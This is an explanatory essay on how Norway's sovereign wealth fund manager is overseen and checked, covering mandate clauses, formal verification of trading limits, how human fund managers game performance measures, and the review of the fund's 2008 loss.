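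The Supervisory Council is the Storting's own check on the bank, with 15 members whom the Storting elects for four-year terms. They have an office of seven staff, read the minutes of every Executive Board meeting and hire consultants for larger reviews. In 2025 they met eight times and dealt with 114 items. The council can examine the procedures and documents behind a decision, but it may not review how the Executive Board uses its discretion.

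Such a review depends on what the bank tells the reviewers. In 2024 the consultancy Menon Economics examined the fund's Israeli investments for the council and concluded that the bank was following its mandate and guidelines. A year later, the council found that the bank seemed to have more freedom to sell shares because of risk than anyone had mentioned during the review. The bank replied that the rules had not changed, but conceded that it could have communicated more clearly. Menon may well have been right that the bank was complying, but the council had not known how much freedom the rules gave the bank.

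The council also appoints the external auditor, currently EY. Auditors normally confirm a fund's holdings with its custodians, the banks that keep its securities, and test prices against outside sources. The National Audit Office, which audits the state's accounts for the Storting, can build on EY's review instead of repeating it. Both concentrate on the accounts, and the council's overview of EY's tasks in 2025 lists no separate assignment to recalculate tracking error.

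The ministry's mandate requires the bank to follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a set of rules for calculating and presenting investment returns. According to the *GIPS report 2025* from Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), an outside firm has verified NBIM from the end of 1997 to the end of 2025. A GIPS verifier tests whether a firm's methods follow the standards and whether the firm applies those methods, but does not vouch for any particular return.

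| Checker | Main source of figures | Recalculates them? |
|---|---|---|
| NBIM's risk and compliance units | NBIM's own systems | Yes, for the investment limits |
| Supervisory Council | The bank's minutes and reports, consultants' reviews | Occasionally |
| EY | NBIM's accounts and outside evidence | Partly, for the accounts |
| National Audit Office | EY's review | Can rely on EY |
| GIPS verifier | NBIM's records | In samples |
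| Outside valuers of property and energy infrastructure | Their own valuations, at least once a year | Yes, but only asset values |

The ministry could fill the gap on risk limits without changing the mandate. It already has to approve the bank's method for calculating expected tracking error. The bank must also give the ministry, and outside firms working for it, any data the ministry asks for in the format it specifies. One of these firms could recalculate the fund's risk figures before each quarterly meeting between the ministry and the bank. It should get the holdings from the custodians and the index weights from the index providers, because a firm that took both from NBIM would be checking little more than NBIM's arithmetic.

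### Which clauses a checker can settle

The Executive Board has replaced its 2019 rules with Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*. The new text drops the ceiling of 1.5 percent of the fund on one company's shares, which the largest technology companies had outgrown. Together with the ministry's mandate, it contains clauses that differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them:

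| Clause | Type | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of the voting shares in one company | Exact | A count of shares |
| At least 60% overlap with the share index | Exact | Holdings and index weights |
| Expected tracking error of at most 1.25 points | Depends on a model | Agreement on the risk model |
| Organise the management "with the aim that" tracking error stays within 1.25 points | Duty of effort | Records of what the manager did |
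| The structure of mandates must ensure diversification | Judgement | An expert's opinion |

The two rows on tracking error come from the same clause, so if tracking error passes 1.25 points, a checker also has to look at the manager's forecasts, its internal warning levels and what it did as the figure rose. Norges Bank's 2019 rules required NBIM to invest so that it could stay within the numerical limits "with a reasonable degree of assurance". That sentence at least gave a checker a standard to apply, but the current rules omit it. A parliament can make a duty of effort easier to check by adding exact steps, such as a notice to the ministry when tracking error reaches 1.0 points and a written plan within ten working days.

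Redrafting a rule can turn a required result into an aim. In 2019 the fund had to hold at least 7.5 percent of its value in the government bonds of five large countries. Now NBIM only has to organise its management with that aim, and bonds issued by the European Union also count. Requiring only an aim is sensible, since the manager may need to sell those bonds in a crisis, but it makes a breach harder to establish.

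The rule on property has become more exact. In 2017 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance required the unlisted property portfolio to be "well diversified geographically, across sectors and individual properties". The ministry has since dropped that clause and relies on limits that the Executive Board sets. The board allows 30–70 percent of the portfolio in North America and 20–60 percent in Europe, with 20–60 percent in offices and up to 40 percent in logistics. Anyone with a list of the holdings can check whether the portfolio meets these limits. But a portfolio with 60 percent in Manhattan offices, 10 percent in American warehouses and 30 percent in European warehouses would meet them all, and few people would call it well diversified. It would be better to keep both the limits and the general duty to diversify, as the board did in 2019.

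### Two clauses as formal conditions

To check the limit on voting shares, a program has to test one condition for every company that the clause does not exempt:

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ ≤ 0.10 × S

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of voting shares in the manager's separate portfolios, and S is the number of voting shares the company has issued. The shares have to be added together because no single portfolio shows the whole stake. At the end of 2025 NBIM had 281 share and bond mandates, 111 of them with outside firms, according to the fund's annual report for 2025.

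Writing the rule this way requires choices that the ordinary wording leaves open. The clause limits voting shares, but a voting share can carry more than one vote. Suppose a company has 100 million A shares with ten votes each and 900 million B shares with one vote each. A fund with 20 million A shares and 70 million B shares owns 9 percent of the voting shares but controls 14.2 percent of the votes.

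The clause also needs to specify whose shares count. The 2017 version limited the fund's equity portfolio, but the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's current version limits what "the Bank" may own. Norges Bank also holds shares in its foreign exchange reserves, and a literal reading would include them. The fund's largest stake at the end of 2025 was 9.7 percent, so another 0.4 percent of the same company in the reserves would have put the bank over the limit. The annual report still describes it as a limit on the equity portfolio. Shares that the fund has lent out raise a similar question, because the borrower gets the votes. The ministry should settle these points, because otherwise the programmer would have to guess, and would in effect be writing part of the mandate.

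For tracking error, the condition is √(w′Σw) ≤ 1.25 percentage points, with the active weights w and covariance matrix Σ defined earlier. An independent checker of the two conditions needs these inputs:

| Input | Where to get it independently |
|---|---|
| Holdings | Custodians |
| Number of voting shares issued | Company filings and stock exchanges |
| Index weights | FTSE Russell and Bloomberg, adjusted for the ministry's own rules |
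| Prices | A data supplier that NBIM does not control |
| Covariances | A second risk model |
| Risk of unlisted property | Outside valuations and the checker's own assumptions |

Two competent checkers can agree on every holding and still disagree about the risk, because their models may assume different correlations. The portfolio with 66 percent in shares had a tracking error of 0.60 points when the correlation between shares and bonds was 0.2. With a correlation of −0.2 it would be 0.69. If the manager's model used the first correlation and gave 1.15 points for a larger position of the same kind, a model using the second would give 1.32, which is over the limit. The mandate should therefore name the model whose result counts, and the ministry can investigate when the two results are far apart. The checker must not use the manager's model, since that would reproduce its errors. This could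 happen with unlisted property if a checker bought the model that NBIM uses, which comes from the data company MSCI.

An outsider can also compare forecasts with results. The fund trailed its benchmark by 3.37 points in 2008 and beat it by 4.13 points in 2009, when the limit was 1.5 points. If active returns followed a normal distribution, a fund that used the whole limit would have a gap as large as 2008's about once in 40 years. Two such years in a row are strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

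### From a clause to a blocked order

Large asset managers usually code their limits into the system that sends orders to the market. A pre-trade check calculates what the fund would hold after each order and blocks any order that would break a limit. The calculation is the same whether a person or an AI system placed the order.

Suppose a company has 1,000 million voting shares and the fund owns 97 million. An order for 5 million more would take the stake to 10.2 percent, above the 10 percent limit, so the system blocks it. The check is harder if two portfolio managers each order 2 million shares at the same moment. Either order alone would pass, bringing the total to 99 million, but together they bring it to 101 million. The system therefore has to count open orders as if they had already gone through. An outside firm's system normally covers only that firm's own portfolio, so NBIM has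 to give each firm a fixed part of what is left under the limit or accept that it will discover some breaches afterwards.

An end-of-day check repeats the calculation with the final holdings and closing prices, and also catches breaches that no order caused. If the company in the example buys back and cancels 40 million of its shares and the fund sells none, the fund's stake rises from 9.7 to 10.1 percent.

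The checker then needs to know whether trading or the market caused the breach, and usually finds out by rerunning the limit check with yesterday's holdings and today's market data. If the fund would still have been over the limit, the market caused the breach; otherwise, the day's trades did.

This test can mislead when the manager and an outside event both contributed to a breach. Low-rated bonds may make up at most 5 percent of the bond portfolio. Suppose they account for 48 million out of 1,000 million, the manager swaps 1.5 million of safer bonds for low-rated ones, and a rating agency downgrades another 1.5 million the same day. The total is now 51 million, or 5.1 percent, although neither change alone would have broken the limit. The test attributes the breach to the manager, but a test using today's holdings and yesterday's ratings would attribute it to the agency.

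The Executive Board's rules distinguish between causes of a breach for unlisted assets, but not for shares and bonds. If a breach in unlisted assets is "primarily due to market development", Norges Bank Investment Management may even increase the exposure slightly to protect the fund's financial interest. The rules don't define "primarily". A mandate that treats market-driven breaches differently from others should state how to calculate the cause, because the manager will otherwise choose the method after the breach.

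### What a mathematical proof would add

Programmers normally test software by running it on a selection of cases. With formal verification, they prove mathematically that it meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, and a separate program checks the proof. A specification for the pre-trade check could require that, if the fund starts at or below 10 percent and the number of issued shares does not change, no combination of approved orders can take it above 10 percent. A program that ignored open orders would not meet this specification, because it could approve the two simultaneous orders that together take the fund over the limit.

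In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich applied these methods to the rules that exchanges and private trading venues use to match buyers with sellers. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko presented a programming language for legislation in *Catala* (2021). When they used it to code the French rules for family benefits, they found an error in the government's official program. Most investment limits are simpler than benefit law, so the method should work for them too.

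The main obstacle to machine-checked proofs has been the labor they take. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI models can now write such proofs, which should reduce the labor needed.

Each proof establishes only a narrow claim. A program proved free of memory errors, for example, may still calculate the wrong answer. Many programs can share a specification such as "no memory errors", but somebody who understands the mandate has to write the specification for an investment limit. If proofs become easy enough to produce, a ministry could reasonably write specifications for its exact limits and require the manager to prove that its software meets them.

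Even then, the proof would cover only the code. If a data file lists 1,100 million voting shares for a company that has issued 1,000 million, a verified program with a 10 percent ownership limit will let the fund buy 110 million, which is 11 percent of the actual total.

A proof also cannot show that the rule serves its purpose. When FTSE Russell reclassifies a company in the fund as a crude oil producer, the ministry's mandate keeps the company's shares in the investable universe for another twelve months. The ministry presumably wanted to give the manager time to sell, but the clause does not forbid buying more during those months. A proof would therefore confirm that a program allowing such purchases complied with the clause.

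## Detecting managers who meet the limits but defeat their purpose

A manager can stay inside every limit in a mandate and still leave the owner with more risk or a lower return than the reports suggest. AI researchers use the term "specification gaming" for similar behaviour in their systems. Economists have studied how people do it, mostly in American mutual funds, hedge funds, pension plans and banks, but none of their evidence concerns NBIM.

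### Choosing an easy benchmark

A manager who buys small companies but names an index of large ones as the benchmark will look skilful whenever small companies outperform large ones. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, found that almost one-third of actively managed, diversified US share funds named a benchmark that did not match their style. Investors put more money into funds that had beaten the named benchmark, even after Sensoy allowed for better measures of performance. Sensoy concludes that the evidence fits a deliberate effort to attract money, though it can't show what any particular manager intended.

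According to *Mutual Fund Managers* (2017), Norway's private mutual funds choose their own benchmarks, with only non-binding advice from their trade association. The GPFG's manager can't choose its own benchmark.

The choice of benchmark matters most for unlisted companies, which no index matches closely. The economist Ludovic Phalippou found that buyout funds, which buy companies largely with borrowed money, beat the S&P 500 by 5.7 percentage points a year. But the average fund did 3.1 points worse than an index of small companies with borrowing added, which is closer to what the funds owned.

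Niklas Augustin, Matteo Binfarè and Elyas Fermand studied the private equity benchmarks of 210 US public pension plans from 2001 to 2021. Two-thirds of the plans compared their private equity returns with an index of listed shares, often with about 3 percentage points added, and roughly a quarter used benchmarks specific to private equity, according to Institutional Investor's *Public Pensions Frequently Change Their Private Equity Benchmarks*. The plans' consultants also gain from an easy benchmark, because they win more business when their clients beat it.

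Managers sometimes have good reasons to change a benchmark. Clark (2025), in *EDHEC*, argues that listed shares have done so well that comparison with them misrepresents the private equity results of eight large Canadian pension plans. That may be right, but people rarely make this argument while the old benchmark is easy to beat. A change deserves suspicion when it follows several poor years and the new benchmark would have been easier to beat in those years. CPP Investments' change in fiscal 2025 meets both conditions. This doesn't prove bad faith, but the manager should have to explain the change.

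An owner can test a fund's benchmark by finding the mix of cheap index funds that moved most like the fund, and comparing that mix's returns with the fund's. Swedroe's *The Long-Run Performance of US Public Pension Funds* explains how Richard Ennis did something similar for those funds, using a mix of shares and bonds that matched their risk. The mandate can also require the manager to keep publishing results against the old benchmark for several years after the benchmark changes.

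### Reporting safer holdings than the fund has

To sort bond funds by credit quality, the mutual fund rater Morningstar relied on a questionnaire in which each fund stated how much of its money was in bonds of each credit rating. *Don't Take Their Word for It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compared the answers of 675 US funds with their actual holdings between 2003 and 2018. On average, the funds reported that 1.7 percent of their holdings were unrated, but the true figure was 6.5 percent.

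The errors mostly made funds look safer. In the main estimate, about 24 percent of funds belonged in a riskier class than their official one in 2017 and 2018, and other assumptions raised the figure to as much as 31.4 percent. The misclassified funds earned about 3 basis points a month more than other funds in their official class. They received 0.38 more Morningstar stars and charged annual fees 0.11 percentage points higher. Their advantage in returns disappeared when Chen and colleagues compared them with funds of similar risk.

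Morningstar blamed almost all of the discrepancy on its formula's treatment of unrated bonds. Chen and colleagues replied that their results held even without the funds that owned any unrated bonds, and that unrated bonds had yields much like those of junk bonds. This is a strong reply, but the rise in yearly misclassifications, from 9 in 2009 to 307 in 2011, is less damning than it looks. It came after Morningstar began to penalise weak bonds far more heavily, so reporting errors that had hardly mattered before could now move a fund into another class. Under the new scores, AAA bonds count as 0, AA bonds as 0.56 and unrated bonds as 49.44. A fund that wrongly reports 5 percent of its money as AAA instead of unrated lowers its score by about 2.5, more than four times the gap between an all-AAA fund and an all-AA one.

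A supposedly safe portfolio that loses money whenever junk bonds crash has probably been misclassified. The owner can prevent this by having a checker work out the risk class from the individual holdings. The GPFG's 5 percent limit on low-rated bonds is only as reliable as the ratings behind it, so a mandate should state whose ratings count and how to treat unrated bonds.

### Raising risk after a bad start

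Suppose a manager is 1 percentage point behind the benchmark at mid-year and gets a bonus only for finishing ahead. If tracking error over the remaining months is 0.5 points, the chance of catching up is about 2 percent. Raising tracking error to 2 points increases that chance to 31 percent without improving the owner's expected return, and the manager has little to lose by doing so.

Brown, Harlow and Starks looked for this pattern in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using monthly returns of 334 American growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year raised their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily returns for 230 funds, and the effect disappeared. A few monthly returns give a poor estimate of volatility, so the original result may have been a statistical artefact. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that the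 behaviour depends on how much managers fear losing their jobs. In weak markets, when more managers lose their jobs, those who were behind tended to cut risk.

Hedge funds provide somewhat better evidence, perhaps because their performance fees are so large. In *Compensation Option, Managerial Incentives and Risk-Shifting in Hedge Funds*, Kazemi and Li found that managers raised volatility when their results were too poor to earn a performance fee, except at small, young or hard-to-trade funds.

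A cap on tracking error does little to stop a manager from taking more risk late in the year to improve the results that determine pay. A manager who normally runs a tracking error of 0.4 percentage points can triple it without reaching Norway's limit of 1.25. The owner should therefore plot expected tracking error, calculated from holdings, against the year's results so far. Basing pay on results over overlapping periods of several years also helps, because pay then doesn't depend entirely on how one year ends.

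### Selling insurance against rare events

Now suppose a manager sells other investors insurance against a market crash. The strategy earns 0.3 percentage points in 97 years out of 100 and loses 12 points in the other three. Its expected return is:

0.97 × 0.3 − 0.03 × 12 = −0.07 points a year

The chance of going five years without a loss is 0.97⁵, or 86 percent, and the chance of going 20 years without one is 54 percent. A fund the size of the GPFG would report gains of about NOK 64 billion a year until it lost about NOK 2,550 billion.

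In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (2002), Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues calculated how much such trades can raise the Sharpe ratio, a fund's average return above the safe interest rate divided by its volatility. They assumed that options were fairly priced and that the manager had no skill. A manager who started with a share index with a ratio of 0.63 could reach 0.73 by selling a single kind of option, and 0.75 at most. The manager gives up the largest gains and accepts worse losses in a crash in return for steady income. The same method raises the information ratio.

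Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, boasted the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. Its manager told the Art Institute of Chicago that the fund could lose money only if certain shares fell by more than 30 percent. The museum lost nearly $43 million.

Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager without skill can fake outperformance by selling bets on an unlikely event, adding the proceeds to the fund and pledging the whole fund to pay the winners. If the bets are fairly priced, the manager can produce any record of outperformance with a probability of 1 divided by the ratio of the fund's final value to the benchmark's. For a lead of 0.3 percent a year over five years, that probability is 1/1.003⁵, or 98.5 percent. In the remaining 1.5 percent of cases, the fund loses everything. Modest outperformance is the easiest kind to fake, which is a problem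 for large sovereign funds because it is what they aim for.

Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, working with Goetzmann and Spiegel, looked for a score that a manager without skill could not expect to raise by such trades. With yearly returns, their measure is:

Θ = 1/(1 − ρ) × ln{average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ)}

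Here r is the fund's return in each year and r_f is the safe interest rate. The constant ρ, usually between 2 and 4, sets how heavily the score penalises risk. Rácz (2019) explains in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* that the score also treats each period separately, so a manager can't improve it just by switching to safe assets after a lucky start.

The table shows the insurance strategy's results on several measures. The score uses ρ = 3, with the benchmark's return in place of the safe rate.

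| Measure | After five clean years | Over a typical 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average active return | +0.30 points | −0.07 points |
| Tracking error | 0 | 2.1 points |
| Average result in the worst 2.5% of years | +0.30 points | −12 points |
| Manipulation-proof score | +0.30 points | −0.15 points |

The score penalizes the strategy more than a simple average does, but only after the loss has happened. If many managers ran the strategy for five years, their average score would be −0.13 points, but 86 percent of them would score +0.30. The score is therefore better for ranking many managers than for judging one.

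An implausibly smooth record is a warning sign. Goetzmann and colleagues imagined analysts who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better. A fund that followed them would still have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because even perfect choices earn more in some years than in others. Rácz describes a "doubt ratio" that uses the same idea. It is roughly twice a fund's average return above the safe rate, divided by the variance of its returns, plus 1. A share portfolio that earns 5 percent above the safe rate with 15 percent volatility has a doubt ratio of 5.4. In a test on 1,710 hedge funds, 34 had ratios above 150, and other statistical methods also flagged about 80 percent of those.

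The owner learns more from the fund's positions than from its returns. A checker should work out how much the fund would lose if shares fell by 40 percent in a month, counting every option and similar contract. Norway's expected-shortfall limit relies on a model whose data start in 2007, so it might catch a manager who sold insurance against a repeat of 2008 but miss one who sold insurance against something that hasn't happened since 2007.

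Changes to pay are a weaker remedy. If the owner in the example held back the bonus for five years, the manager would still collect it 86 percent of the time. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that neither postponing bonuses nor reclaiming them after losses stops the gaming unless the owner can see the manager's positions and strategies.

### Smoothing the value of private assets

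Valuers of buildings and private companies usually start from the last valuation and from sales that closed months ago, so even honest estimates lag behind the market. Suppose each year's reported return is half of that year's true return plus half of the previous year's reported return. A 30 percent fall then appears as a loss of 15 percent in the first year and 7.5 percent in the second. If the true volatility is 15 percent, the reported volatility is 8.7 percent.

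Smoothing can be detected because each reported return helps to predict the next. In the example, the correlation between one year's reported return and the next is 0.5, even if the true returns are unrelated. An analyst who has estimated the lag can recover the true return by doubling this year's reported return and subtracting last year's.

In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?* (2009), Bollen and Pool found that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses. The imbalance was absent in the three months before an audit and among funds that held easily traded assets, which is hard to explain by skill and suggests misreporting. In private equity, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2019) found that some weak managers raised their valuations while seeking money for a new fund. The best managers probably understated theirs, so an owner can't simply mark every valuation down.

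A manipulation-proof score doesn't solve this problem, because it resists trading tricks but still depends on accurate reports. Smoothing the reported returns can raise the score, although Rácz writes that it cannot. With a safe rate of zero and ρ = 3, returns of +20 percent one year and −10 percent the next score 1.8 points a year. If the manager reports the same total gain as 3.9 percent in each year, the score rises to 3.8.

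The most direct check is to compare each asset's sale price with its last valuation before the sale. If a fund's buildings regularly sell for 10 percent less than their valuations, the ones it still owns are probably worth less than the accounts show. The owner should also choose the valuers and change them from time to time, since a valuer who depends on the manager for work has a reason to report the values the manager wants.

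### Changing the risk model: JPMorgan in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's surplus deposits. In 2012 it lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The bank limited value at risk, an estimate of the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for several days. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily while they waited for a new model. The new model arrived at the end of the month and cut the office's estimate from $132 million to $66 million, although the positions were no safer. The net size of the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter.

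One of the office's own analysts had built the model, which ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. JPMorgan's internal inquiry later found that one formula mistakenly divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were. Another of the bank's risk measures pointed to a possible loss of $6.3 billion in a year, but the office's head of market risk dismissed it as garbage. Meanwhile, traders had begun to value their positions at the more favourable end of dealers' quoted prices, which concealed more than $400 million of losses by mid-March. The bank abandoned the new model in May.

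The clearest warning was a change of method that halved measured risk just as the office needed room under its limit. Under Norway's two-year rule on publishing figures by the old method, the bank's supervisors would have seen both figures. A parliament could go further and keep the old model's figure binding for the first six months. The manager would gain no immediate room from a new model and would have less reason to rush its adoption.

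### Deceit and honest optimization

In the JPMorgan case, even prosecutors struggled to establish who had meant to deceive. They charged two former employees over the valuations in 2013 and dropped the charges in 2017. An owner often has less evidence than a prosecutor, but may not need to establish intent.

Foster and Young distinguish a con artist, who knows he can't beat the market, from an unskilled manager who sincerely believes he can. Under the usual fees, both earn the most from strategies that expose investors to rare, large losses. A manager may also sell crash insurance simply because it has done well for ten years and the owner rewards good ten-year records. That manager has not lied and may not realise that the strategy loses money on average.

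Whether the manager lied or only exploited the measure matters mainly for how the owner should respond. False answers to a questionnaire or false valuations justify dismissal and perhaps prosecution. If the manager has described every position accurately and stayed within the limits, the owner should change the measure, because a new manager facing the same incentives would probably do the same. The two cases are easier to tell apart if the manager, when recording the reasons for an investment beforehand, also states when the strategy would lose the most.

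### What close monitoring costs

Statistical warning signs produce many false alarms. Suppose four of a fund's 200 portfolio managers are gaming their limits, and a test catches 80 percent of such managers but also flags 5 percent of honest ones. It will flag about three of the four and about ten honest managers. The fund should therefore ask about a flagged manager's positions before raising the possibility of misconduct.

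Managers also adapt to being watched. The safest way to avoid suspicion is to copy the index while charging for active management, which is called closet indexing. Suppose a fund charges 1 percent a year, copies the index with 80 percent of its money and invests the rest actively. If an index fund costs 0.1 percent, the owner is paying about 4.6 percent a year for the actively managed part. In 2020 Norway's Supreme Court ordered DNB, the country's largest bank, to compensate about 180,000 customers of a share fund that had charged for active management but stayed too close to its index.

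A manager may be closet indexing if its holdings don't match what it promises or charges for. High overlap with the index is not enough to show this, since a manager may openly aim to stay close to the benchmark, as NBIM does.

*Portfolio Performance and Agency*, by Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, offers a theoretical reason to still keep some limits. If a manager can credibly report what the research has found, the best contract restricts the choice of portfolio and pays a bonus for beating the benchmark. If the manager can't, they may do little research and claim that it led to no strong view. The owner may then have to pay extra for strong views, which restores some of the incentive to gamble. A parliament that doesn't want to pay for this should consider an index fund, which costs less than an active manager who avoids taking positions.

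## Reviewing the manager after a loss

The GPFG lost 23.3 percent in 2008, its worst year up to then. The benchmark that politicians had chosen lost 19.9 percent, so the manager was responsible for the remaining 3.37 percentage points. NBIM put the total loss at NOK 633 billion, which makes the manager's part about NOK 90 billion. A parliament reviewing a loss should first separate the manager's part from the benchmark's.

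### Which positions lost the money

The fund's shares fell by 40.7 percent, while the shares in the index fell by 39.6 percent. The fund's bonds lost 0.5 percent, while the bonds in the index gained 6.1 percent. Bonds therefore caused 2.56 percentage points of the manager's shortfall and shares 0.81. NBIM's *Government Pension Fund*, the annual report for 2008, estimates how much each kind of position contributed. The last column below converts those estimates into approximate percentage points of the fund's return.

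| Position | Part of the bond or share shortfall | Effect on the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds backed by American mortgages | 40% of bonds | −1.0 |
| Bonds from European banks | Almost a third of bonds | −0.8 |
| Cash from securities lending, reinvested in short-term funds | 10% of bonds | −0.3 |
| Interest-rate swaps | 10% of bonds | −0.3 |
| Inflation-linked bonds, especially Japanese | 10% of bonds | −0.3 |
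| Bets on price gaps between closely related shares | 35% of shares | −0.3 |
| NBIM's own industry specialists | 30% of shares | −0.2 |
| New shares bought from companies raising capital | 20% of shares | −0.2 |
| Outside share managers | 15% of shares | −0.1 |

Few of these bonds were junk, and at the end of 2008, 64 percent of the bond portfolio had the top credit rating. But the fund held far fewer government bonds than the index and more bonds that were hard to sell in a crisis. The prices of these hard-to-sell bonds fell together when investors wanted cash.

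The same thing happened to some of the share positions. The mining company BHP Billiton had shares listed in Britain and Australia with identical rights, yet the gap between their prices briefly exceeded 25 percent. An investor who bet that such a gap would close could eventually be right and still report a large loss that year.

### What the risk measure missed

In April 2009 Svein Gjedrem, then the central bank's governor, told the Storting's finance committee that expected tracking error was 0.43 percentage points at the start of 2008 (Gjedrem, 2009, *Management of the Government Pension fund*). He said it rose through the year and passed the limit, then 1.5 points, at the end of October, although NBIM had taken no new active positions. NBIM did not rush to sell. Actual tracking error for the year was 1.84 points.

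Judged by the forecast at the start of the year, a shortfall of 3.37 points is nearly eight standard deviations, which a normal distribution treats as practically impossible. The main error was in the assumed correlations. Suppose a fund has 25 unrelated positions, each with a tracking error of 0.086 points. Together they have a tracking error of 0.43. If the correlation between every pair rises to 0.5, the total becomes:

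0.086 × √(25 + 25 × 24 × 0.5) = 1.55 points

The fund is then over the 1.5-point limit, even though no single position has become more volatile. NBIM had relied on a large number of small positions being independent, but it concedes in its annual report that many of them shared a risk it had not noticed in normal markets.

IPE reported that 2007 was the first year since 1998 in which the fund trailed its benchmark. The fund fell behind by 0.18 percentage points in the third quarter of 2007, 0.44 in the fourth and 0.83 in the first quarter of 2008. The total of about 1.45 points in nine months was more than three times the tracking error expected for a whole year. This warning came six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

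### Buying shares through the crash

The loss became public in March 2009. BBC News' *Norway pension fund loses $92bn* (2009) put it at 125,000 kroner for every Norwegian. Anderson (2009) reported in the Financial Times that the government would review the fund's operations. Such figures combined the fall in the market with the manager's mistakes. They also left out the fund's growth in kroner, from NOK 2,019 billion to NOK 2,275 billion, as new oil money added NOK 384 billion and a weaker krone added NOK 506 billion.

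The fund put all its new money into shares, because it was still raising the proportion it held in shares from 40 to 60 percent, as decided in 2007. NBIM's chief executive, Yngve Slyngstad, told BBC News (2009) that the fund set aside some money for this every week and did not sell bonds to pay for it. By the end of 2008, the fund had bought 40 percent of its shares within the past year. Even so, the proportion held in shares rose only from 47.5 to 49.6 percent, because prices fell almost as fast as the fund bought.

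NBIM was carrying out the owner's plan when it made the purchases, though IPE mistakenly described them as an attempt to make up for the losses on bonds. A manager that had doubled its bets to recover a loss would have deserved a very different review.

Gjedrem defended the plan at the hearing, and the Storting did not reverse it. He argued that most of the fall in bond prices reflected fear and a shortage of buyers rather than likely defaults. He therefore made the testable prediction that the fund would regain a substantial part of the loss unless the economy became much worse.

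### Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer's review

In August 2009, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance announced in *A broad evaluation of active management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* that it had appointed three finance professors to evaluate active management. Their report, *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* (Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer), used monthly returns from January 1998 to September 2009. Up to the end of 2007, the average active return was 0.03 percent a month, with a p-value of 0.01, meaning that a manager whose true average was zero would produce a result at least that far from zero about one time in 100. With the crisis included, the average fell to 0.02 percent and the p-value rose to about 0.57, so the apparently convincing evidence of skill had come from ten years without a serious test.

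They then looked for common risk factors, which are sources of return that many investors can hold without special knowledge of individual companies. Their regression has this general form:

active return = α + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + b₁₀F₁₀ + e

Each F is the return on a factor that month, such as the difference in return between low-rated and high-rated bonds, or between small and large companies. Each b measures how strongly the fund's active return moved with that factor. The constant α is the average active return that the factors don't explain, and e is the remainder each month.

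The ten factors explained about 70 percent of the variation in the fund's active returns. Like the R-squared figures for asset mix, this doesn't measure the average level of returns. Exposure to liquidity and volatility caused most of the losses in 2008. Both exposures tend to earn a little in ordinary months and occasionally lose a lot, much like selling crash insurance, which a manager can do to improve a short record.

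Ang and colleagues also estimated the fund's exposures from data available before the worst losses. When they combined those estimates with how the factors actually moved, the model predicted much of the shortfall. Nobody could have known that liquidity would dry up in 2008, but the ministry could have asked in 2007 how much the fund would lose if it did. The test probably still benefits from some hindsight, because the professors chose their factors after the crisis had made it obvious that liquidity mattered.

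They did not conclude that the fund should avoid these risks, since a patient owner that doesn't need cash can expect a reward for holding assets that others must sell in a panic. They objected that the exposures were a by-product of many managers' separate choices. They wanted the owner to decide openly how much of each factor to hold and to build those amounts into the benchmark, as it already did with shares.

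The advice about openness is stronger than the advice about the benchmark, because an index of liquidity or volatility risk is difficult to build and even harder to explain to parliament. A ministry can get much of the benefit by requiring the manager to report each large factor exposure and how much the fund would lose on it if the factor repeated its worst year, and by capping that loss.

### What changed afterwards

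NBIM substantially cut the number of bond mandates, closed the swap strategy and separated hard-to-sell bonds from the rest. The bank's board added limits on leverage, liquidity and the size of deviations from the index. The ministry later lowered the tracking-error limit to 1 percentage point.

The ministry did not move the factors into the benchmark. It kept a ceiling on tracking error, although Ang and colleagues had recommended a target or a band. They argued that a manager with only a ceiling gets blamed for taking too much risk but never for too little. They also wanted to apply tracking error only to assets that trade easily, but the ministry later applied it to property as well. Active management and the move towards 60 percent in shares both continued.

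In 2009 the fund beat its benchmark by 4.13 points, which supports Gjedrem's explanation of the bond losses. If NBIM had sold in October 2008, it would have missed much of this gain. But the recovery is weak evidence of skill, because the exposures that lost money in 2008 would be expected to earn it back when markets calmed down. The gain also did not quite make up for the 2008 shortfall. If the fund and the benchmark had both started 2008 at 100, they would have ended the year at 76.7 and 80.1, a gap of 3.4. A lead of 4.13 points on 76.7 is worth only 3.2.

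A fair verdict is that NBIM took risks that suited the owner but did not understand how closely they were connected, so it could not warn the owner about them. That was a serious failure of risk management, and the profit in 2009 does not excuse it.

### The later reviews

Norway has since reviewed the manager roughly every four years, which Chazen Global Insights (2014) describes as mandatory. In *Review of the Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund Global* (2014), Ang, Brandt and Denison examined how delegation to Norges Bank could improve expected return and risk compared with the benchmark. In *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management of the Government Pension Fund* (2018), Dahlquist and Ødegaard described the fund as a "mega index fund" that also pursued several active strategies.

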